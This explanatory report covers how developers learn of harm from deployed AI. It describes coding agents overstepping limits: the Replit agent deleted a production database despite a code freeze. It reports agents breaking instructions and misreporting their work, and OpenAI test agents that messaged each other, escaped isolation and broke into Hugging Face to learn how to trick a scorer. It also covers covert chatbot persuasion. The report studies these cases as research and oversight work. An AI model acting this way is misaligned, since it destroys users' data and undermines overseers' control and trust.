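- 26 August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day OpenAI announced planned safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).
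- October 2025: OpenAI published its estimates and its results for the updated GPT-5. One of its tests used a version labelled 3 October.
- November 2025: Seven more suits followed on 6 November. On 25 November OpenAI answered the Raines in court. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.
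- December 2025: The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, brought the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The son's estate sued separately.
- February 2026: The California court grouped twelve cases so that one judge could manage them. This was a procedural step, and the court made no finding about ChatGPT.
- April 2026: A federal judge let the son's estate proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He left open whether the model had caused either death.
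- October 2026: Eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within two days. The states allege, among other things, that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain.

On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting in San Francisco to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

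OpenAI's defence in the Raine case and the family's complaint are more compatible than they seem. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied include both good and dangerous responses to suicidal users, so a chatbot could urge someone to get help a hundred times and still do harm in another exchange. It is harder to determine whether the chatbot caused a death. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. A court can weigh such a history for one person, but developers can't learn from its verdict how often a model makes people worse.

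Lawsuits also reveal faults slowly. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, the first eight cases against OpenAI all concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, but the earliest suit was filed in late August and the other seven in November. Newspapers were quicker, but about four months still passed between the June report and the October version of GPT-5, compared with five days for the emergency fix for GPT-4o's flattery.

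Some of that time went on deciding how to respond once a dangerous conversation had been found. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, seven families sued OpenAI. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty people who were present at the shooting filed further complaints in September. If the families' allegation is true, the detector worked and the failure was in how people responded. But a developer whose flags are mostly wrong can't report every one to the police, so it has to check them further before acting, which takes time.

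Loop time ends when someone confirms the correction, and nobody has clearly done that for this harm. OpenAI showed that ChatGPT gave fewer responses that broke the company's guidelines, but not that fewer people became delusional or suicidal. Showing that would require following users' health for months, with their consent, and comparing them with similar people who used another version or none. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, which would at least spare them the search for volunteers. Collecting data was the slow part of their own project. They spent about five months getting usable logs from 19 people, then used an AI model to label nearly 400,000 messages.

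## Tracing the failures of coding agents in real software environments

Researchers can get records of coding agents much more easily than chat logs from people in distress. The software around an agent normally logs each file it edits and each command it runs, and some programmers publish these logs with their code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore draw on 20,574 real sessions without recruiting anyone. The harm is also often easier to see, because a missing database soon stops something from working. But an agent can alter or destroy the environment in which it failed, which researchers often need to find the cause.

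### What benchmarks leave out

A typical coding benchmark gives an agent a copy of some code, a full description of one problem, and tests that check whether the solution works. If the agent ruins the copy, the evaluator discards it and makes another.

Real work is less tidy. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had chosen to log them publicly. Only 12% of the prompts asked for new code, while 18% asked the agent to explain existing code. More than 45% of the agents' actions were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can run a test but can also delete files or contact other machines. Much of the code is half-finished, and recent changes may exist only on the programmer's computer, so an agent that tidies up can delete the only copy.

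That computer may also hold credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, such as the live "production" database that a company's customers depend on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public cases, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with its tools, its credentials and the authority people have given it. A model that is harmless on a test machine can do great damage on a machine that stores the password to a production database.

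It is often unclear whether an agent has permission to act. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three programmers who had turned off approval prompts for each command because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents then deleted tables from production databases. Both deletions were harmless because the programmers had just created the tables as scratch space and meant to rebuild them. The same command run on a customer table would have been a disaster, and an evaluator who saw only the command could not have told the two cases apart.

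Some actions also can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 23% involved total loss and another 17% partial loss.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", which means he described the software he wanted and left the agent to write it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's count, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

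The agent deleted the production database anyway, including its records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he did, Fortune (2025) reported.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the incident to 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July, TechTarget reported. Within 72 hours of the problems, by SaaStr's account, Replit had announced several changes:

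- It would automatically give each app separate databases for development and for live use.
- It would make it easier to restore earlier versions.
- It would add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.
- It would give the agent access to Replit's own documentation, so that it could describe the recovery options correctly.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is just more generated text, and this agent had already been wrong about the backups. The shared database is a better-supported cause, since Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data.

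More than a year later, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested this explanation. They built a small offline project with a code freeze, a bug to fix and a set of software tests that used the production database. They also built a control, which was identical except that its tests used a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities,

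τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the estimate of τ is about 0.5. With only 15 control sessions, the true harm rate in the control condition could be as high as 20%, but the difference would still be large.

The experiment is strong evidence that a shared database can cause such a deletion. It can't show that Lemkin's agent failed in the same way, because Wang and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs. The agent in the experiment destroys the data by running the tests, whereas SaaStr describes destructive commands issued after queries came back empty.

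The experiment also suggests that Replit's quick repair fixed the product but not the underlying behaviour. Separate databases remove the hazard, but much newer models still make the mistake when the hazard is present. SaaStr doubted that the changes would enforce a code freeze.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. This was not strictly a post-release failure, but the agents damaged real systems outside OpenAI, and the company learned of it late.

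OpenAI had asked the agents to solve ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems, and had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems, as well as some of OpenAI's own.

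The table shows who noticed what. Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and the account of Hugging Face's response comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the incident did not grasp what this meant |
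| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, which staff traced to the evaluation | On-call staff decided that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Staff repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It ended the attack two days after detecting it, and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible |
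| 19–20 July | Another alert at OpenAI led to an investigation | Staff stopped the evaluation and found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The discovery of the link to Hugging Face came about eight weeks after the first observation and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though its technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead of "should". The June alert reached people who correctly connected it to the evaluation but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the run.

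Explaining the agents' behaviour went faster, because the logs included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The groups found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it. Many news stories had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer never ran the check the agents anticipated, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

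OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one training run, and that some earned rewards. The company says only that this may have contributed to the behaviour.

After the incident, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also set clearer rules about who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic for future incidents, since OpenAI had already used this one to improve its monitoring.

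Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed similar accidents, in which their own models hacked real systems during testing.

### What goes wrong in ordinary sessions

Famous incidents give little idea of how coding agents usually fail. Tang and colleagues searched coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, for episodes in which a programmer visibly corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. An AI model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Experts who checked 200 of these judged 93% genuine.

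The table shows the seven forms of failure. The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can take several forms.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | The agent turns a small database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Asked to split results into pages, it builds an endless scroll |
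| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | It announces that an upload succeeded when it had failed |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Its change stops the program from compiling |
| Misdiagnosing a technical problem | 11.6% | It blames stale temporary data for a fault in one file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | It edits the code when the programmer only asked a question |
| Running a command incorrectly | 2.9% | It uses the wrong file path |

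In 90.5% of episodes, the programmer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. In only 11 episodes did the agent do damage that was hard to reverse, such as by rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work, and in most of these it had clearly acted without authorisation. These 11 episodes amount to about one for every 1,900 sessions, so a test of 1,000 similar sessions would more likely than not include none.

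The count of 11 is rough. Severity was the hardest thing to label, and the AI model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases the experts checked. The sample also leaves out private company projects, where an agent may be able to reach more valuable systems.

Failure rates depend heavily on the definition of failure. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers pushed back in 46% of turns. Tang and colleagues counted about 0.05 failure episodes per turn in command-line sessions, most of which came from an earlier version of the collection Baumann and colleagues used. The difference probably comes mainly from what each study counted rather than from the agents. A programmer who replies that a test still fails may be doing ordinary debugging, and several complaints about the same mistake count as one episode. A company comparing two versions of its agent would have to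 use the same definition for both.

Between February 2025 and April 2026 the number of episodes per turn fell, but a growing share involved agents breaking instructions or making false reports, and a shrinking share involved faulty code or wrong diagnoses. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards favour what software can check, such as whether code passes its tests. It is harder to score whether an agent respected a programmer's wishes or described its work honestly. If they are right, the failures that developers can measure offline are disappearing faster than those that only users notice. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models and the ways people used them also changed over this period.

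### Why these failures can be quick to learn from

People who use coding agents are often well placed to notice failures. The most common type of user Baumann and colleagues identified was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent in detail. These users tell the agent what is wrong in their next message, often in technical terms that the developer's engineers can use. By contrast, someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may never complain.

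Researchers can also use software to answer many questions that would otherwise need expert judgement. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, whereas a program can check whether a database still contains its records. Wang and colleagues used ordinary code in this way, instead of a model grader, to decide whether each session had ended in harm.

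A full log then helps investigators trace the failure to its cause. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) centers on the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each one. An investigator can go back through a trajectory to find where the agent first went wrong, much as a programmer steps through a failed program.

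These advantages are shrinking in some kinds of work. Sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% of Baumann and colleagues' sample within eight months. Users in those sessions kept more of the agent's code, either because it was better or because they checked it less. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote. A security weakness can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, so post-release signals about it may arrive as late as those about psychological harm.

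### Why they can be slow to reproduce

Even a complete conversation may not show why a coding agent failed. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 27% of episodes overall, and in nearly half of the episodes that involved faulty code or false reports. The explanation often depended on the state of the project or the running program, which the logs did not record.

To rerun a failure faithfully, an engineer needs the files, the database and the outside services as they were just before the agent acted. The agent may have deleted the database, and the programmer has probably repaired the files since. A website that returned an error may be working again. Simulated tools can replace some of what has changed, but the engineer has to know what to simulate.

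Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in early July, it wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. The record of what the agents had written survived because staff had preserved the service's storage when they took it offline. A company with less experience of security incidents might well have restored the service first and lost that record.

Diagnosis is harder still because a model can act differently each time it is in the same situation. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20% of runs. Even in a perfect copy of the original environment, a single rerun has an 80% chance of going well, and an engineer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If the copy lacks the hazard, such as the shared database, every run may go well, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the failure was a fluke.

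Across all the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the five models they tested made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Of the 72 incidents they studied that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing what its user had asked and missed an ordinary danger.

Their work is also the best evidence that researchers can investigate an incident even after its state is lost. AI agents built 108 offline versions of 96 incidents from public reports, at an average cost of $3.28, and 89% of these reproduced the reported harm. But the researchers favoured incidents with detailed sources and filled gaps with neutral assumptions, so their success rate may not apply to a vague complaint from one user. They also had to check the reports first. Of 253 records, 76 needed correcting and two contradicted their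 sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Reproducing the harm does not always reveal one decisive mistake. Wang and colleagues made a single edit at the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions, which prevented the harm in 118. In the other 90, presumably either the agent reached the same result by another route or the trouble had started earlier. Huo and colleagues describe how trouble can start early, with an agent misunderstanding an instruction at its first step and showing no sign of it until dozens of steps later.

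Tang and colleagues recommend recording snapshots of a project's state alongside the conversation, which would let an engineer restart the agent from just before its mistake. These snapshots would also contain whatever was on the machine at the time, including passwords and customer data.

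## Allowing for which failures get reported

Jason Lemkin found his database empty, ChatGPT users found the flattery ridiculous, and bereaved families went to court. In each case, someone noticed the harm and had a reason to report it. A developer that relies on such reports learns about only some of its model's failures, and those may not be the most harmful ones.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading reports can be. If a failure affects N people and each of them has a probability r of reporting it, the developer can expect

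R = N × r

reports. The developer sees R, but needs to know N. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot tells 1,000 users that a famous actor is a species of fish, and one in five of them reports it. That makes 200 reports. The same chatbot also forgets to mention a tax deduction, which costs 2 million people $20 each. Only one in 100,000 of them works out what happened and complains, so the developer gets 20 reports. The fish looks like a problem ten times as big, although the missing deduction has cost people $40 million.

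### What each channel picks up

The probability of a report depends heavily on the channel. The table gives a rough guide.

| Channel | What it picks up well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Faults that a user sees at once | Harm that the user enjoys or discovers later |
| Written complaints | Faults that cost a customer time or money | Faults that users don't notice or blame on themselves |
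| Social media | Funny or shocking answers that fit in a screenshot | Long or private conversations |
| Journalism | Striking cases with witnesses who will talk | Small, ordinary losses |
| Courts | Severe injury to an identifiable person | Losses too small to justify a lawsuit |
| Incident databases | Specific events that somebody has already made public | Trends without a specific event |
| Legally required reports | Disasters, and a few warning signs of them | Nearly everything else |

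Ratings and complaints also tend to miss harm to people other than the user, because only users can easily submit them. If a chatbot helps a man write a cruel letter to his former wife, he may give it a thumbs-up, while she has no easy way to report the harm.

The slower channels often provide better evidence. A journalist can connect scattered cases that each looked like a fluke, and a court can make a company hand over documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to start from a public document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, when they can. It allows a first-hand social media post when that is the only direct evidence. It also warns that institutions may write documents to protect themselves and that journalists may have only partial access to the facts.

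### Viral incidents and diffuse harms

The "soggy cereal cafe" answer was well suited to social media because it fitted in one screenshot, anyone could try a similar question, and it embarrassed OpenAI, which withdrew the update within days. An engineer who sees such a screenshot can rerun the prompt and has an obvious way to check a fix.

Suppose a chatbot's advice makes millions of people slightly less likely to apologise after a quarrel. None of them can point to when things went wrong, and many would have stayed angry anyway. No single conversation is enough to show the harm, so an engineer has no failure to reproduce. Researchers can detect it only by comparing people who got this advice with similar people who didn't.

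Researchers can end up spending most of their effort on visible failures. Wang and colleagues, for example, could rebuild only coding-agent incidents that someone had described publicly. A developer that trained and tested its agents only on such incidents would mainly reduce failures of the kinds that had already attracted attention.

A well-publicized failure can still be serious, and GPT-4o's flattery was both embarrassing and widespread. But a developer can't tell from the number of reports whether a failure is widespread or only embarrassing. Publicity also changes r. If a newspaper describes a fault and affected users become three times as likely to report it, reports will triple even though the model hasn't changed, and the developer may mistake the rise for a regression.

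A developer can sometimes correct for missing reports by comparing two reporting channels, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose 200 affected users complain to the company, 150 post about the fault online, and 30 do both. If complaining and posting are independent, about 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 people were affected. But people who complain are probably also more likely to post, which makes the estimate too low. If nobody notices the fault, nobody reports it, and no correction can recover the number of people affected.

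### How incident databases choose their cases

The AI Incident Database began with a search engine. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes drawing the first cases from the top three pages of Google results. Today people submit reports and editors decide which ones describe an incident. Atherton and McGregor's guide has editors ask five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model?
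- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The first question excludes most diffuse harm. If a study finds a pattern but no identifiable events, editors file it as an "issue", a separate category for hazards and general concerns. The AI Incident Database gives the example of an article about the risks of deepfakes for internet relationships, which isn't an incident because "We lack a specific example". Under these rules, a single court filing with invented citations is an incident, but Anthropic's measurement of sycophancy in guidance conversations would presumably be an issue at most.

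The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on news alone. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that is largely automatic:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
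2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have led to it.
3. The models classify the individual articles as well, and the most common label among the articles decides the event's final label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three leading articles and checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

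The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD says later articles will probably appear as a separate event, so a slowly developing story may count twice. The monitor can also combine separate problems into one event. OECD's *AI Systems Cause Security and Operational Risks in Cybersecurity and Forensics*, for example, covers the rapid discovery of software flaws, large numbers of false bug reports and undetectable tampering with DNA data. The methods page gives the number of incidents and hazards per day as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another.

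Even with a perfect count of failures, calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of conversations in which the failure could have happened. If a company has 10 recorded incidents in a billion conversations and a smaller rival has 5 in 100 million, the rival has half as many recorded incidents but five times the recorded rate. If journalists are also ten times as likely to write about the bigger company's failures, the rival's true rate is 50 times as high.

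Aviation deaths can be measured as a rate because fatal crashes are hard to hide and airlines know how far they fly. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI failure rates are harder to measure because most failures leave no obvious evidence, and although developers know how many conversations their models have, outsiders usually don't.

Atherton and McGregor expect the remaining biases to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they warn against presenting counts as comparative safety rates. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some get a growing share of attention, some get a shrinking share, and some come and go. These trends need similar care, because a theme's share can shrink while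 its number of cases rises if coverage of the other themes grows faster.

A database of reported failures is good evidence that a type of failure exists, and researchers looking for ideas for new tests should read it, but it doesn't reliably show which type deserves the most work.

### What the law requires developers to report

Two American states have passed laws requiring some reports. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The main duties below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

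| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
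| Annual summaries start | 2027 | 2028 |

These deadlines sound strict, but they apply only to a "critical safety incident", which both statutes define in the same four ways:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
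- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

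Diffuse harm therefore falls outside the definition. A chatbot that damaged the health of 10,000 people in separate conversations would have hurt far more than 50, but not in a single incident, and bad advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. GPT-4o's flattery and the Replit deletion wouldn't qualify either. One person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot is slightly harder to classify, because neither statute defines "loss of control". The phrase most naturally means that a developer can no longer direct or stop its model, though a lawyer might argue for a wider meaning.

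The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers something, so a developer never has to report a harm it doesn't notice. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first warning signs to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that search.

Members of the public can also report incidents, and California has a Cal OES portal where they can do so confidentially. The state offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review anyone else's. Outside researchers will learn little from either kind, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the annual summaries will contain only anonymised, combined information. Legislators may receive California's reports, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets.

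There is a good argument for a narrow definition, because a state office that received every bad answer from every chatbot would be unable to find the dangerous ones. CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless recommends gathering data on small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. For small problems, regular estimates of how common they are would probably be more useful than a report on each case. OpenAI's figures on users in distress were such an estimate, but the company published them voluntarily.

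### A harm that nobody could have reported

Some harms leave the people affected with nothing to report. Suppose a chatbot quietly argues against its users' political views whenever politics comes up. Each user sees a few reasonable arguments over several weeks. People change their minds for many reasons, so even someone who read every conversation couldn't tell how much the chatbot had contributed. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that uses the same chatbot without these arguments.

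Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, set up such a comparison. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

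Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

An effect of 0.034 is very hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.086, so the true effect could be anywhere from about -0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow that range, but a simple comparison would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out a large effect than at establishing a tiny one. That is still useful, since even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

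This feared harm proved small, which is a reason not to assume that harms the reporting channels miss must be serious. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because those experiments put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. The effects of open persuasion can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points at first, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted them again in September.

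Eight days before the covert experiment appeared, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that AI's persuasive power in studies wasn't showing up in the real world. That is probably right about large effects, which should leave some trace. But for covert persuasion, a lack of known cases is weak evidence, much weaker than the experiment, because victims wouldn't know it had happened to them.

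But the study covers only one kind of influence. The chatbot argued only when a single policy came up, so people who rarely discussed the economy may have seen few of its arguments. It also argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them, and people may resist agreement less than argument.

An AI agent might build the chatbot for an experiment like this and analyse the answers within a day, but researchers would still have to wait eight weeks to learn how eight weeks of use affects people.

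## Studying real conversations while protecting privacy

Developers learn from reports only what somebody chose to report, but they usually have the conversations too. Staff could never read millions of chats a day, and people who ask a chatbot about a divorce or a tumour don't expect its developers to read what they write. Keyword searches find only the failures that somebody has already thought of.

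Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study real conversations while protecting users' privacy. Language models read the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's design and tests. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, also titled *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024).

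### How Clio works

Suppose a man tells Claude that his landlord, whom he names, has kept his deposit (an invented case). Clio processes his conversation as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of conversations, such as a million from one week, which happens to include his.
2. It extracts features, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary software counts the messages, and a small model answers questions such as what the user wanted, or how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.
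3. The small model must summarise the request in at most two sentences, without names, places, phone numbers or any other proper nouns. Here it might write that the user wanted help recovering a rental deposit.
4. Another program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then sorts the lists into groups.
5. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
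6. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a name, perhaps "Help tenants in disputes with landlords", and a short description.
7. A model checks each description and removes any group whose description contains private information.
8. Models arrange the remaining groups in a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse from broad themes down to narrow ones.

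The algorithm in step 4 is k-means. It looks for k centres, c₁ to cₖ, that make the sum

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖eᵢ − cⱼ‖²

as small as possible, where eᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i. In other words, every summary should lie close to the centre of its own group. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, because people running networks of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. In 2024 a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

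When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Staff using Clio found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. They also found that Anthropic's existing filters often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs. Most of the examples Tamkin and colleagues describe involve misbehaving users. Finding a misbehaving model is harder because the user's request may look normal.

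### How well it works

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly, partly because Claude was evasive when writing and sorting such material. Staff also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Claude's concern scores for those conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the staff's scores.

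Most of these tests measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns readers not to cite the accuracy figures as evidence for groups describing Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original tests did not cover. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong, and it may label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". The instructions for naming groups add to this bias by favouring names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option. It also advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

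For the privacy test, a model rated how easily someone could identify a person or small organisation from the text. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% after summarisation and none of the final group descriptions. But the last result rests on a much smaller sample, because a few thousand conversations form far fewer groups. If there were 50 groups, for example, finding no leaks would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%.

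Outsiders have since tried to break the protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output. Anthropic also gave a laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from results Anthropic was about to publish. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considered another attack, in which someone plants conversations so that a victim's chat ends up in a small group with them. It judged this possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen.

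### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy protection depends partly on a model following an instruction to leave out personal details. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that such a guarantee is hard to state formally and may not hold as models change. Its framework instead uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record.

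Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a collection into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

When ε and δ are both small, an outsider who studies the result can hardly tell whether a particular conversation was in the collection. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.04 means one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. An ε of 5 protects privacy much less, because one conversation can then make a result up to about 148 times as likely.

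The procedure provides this guarantee by adding random noise to its counts. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations when ε is 1, and about 35 when ε is 0.04. Noise that large barely changes a count of 10,000 conversations, but it hides a group of 20.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first tool of this kind with differential privacy. It finds the centres of groups of conversations with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that fall below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and another model writes the group's description using only the most frequent keywords.

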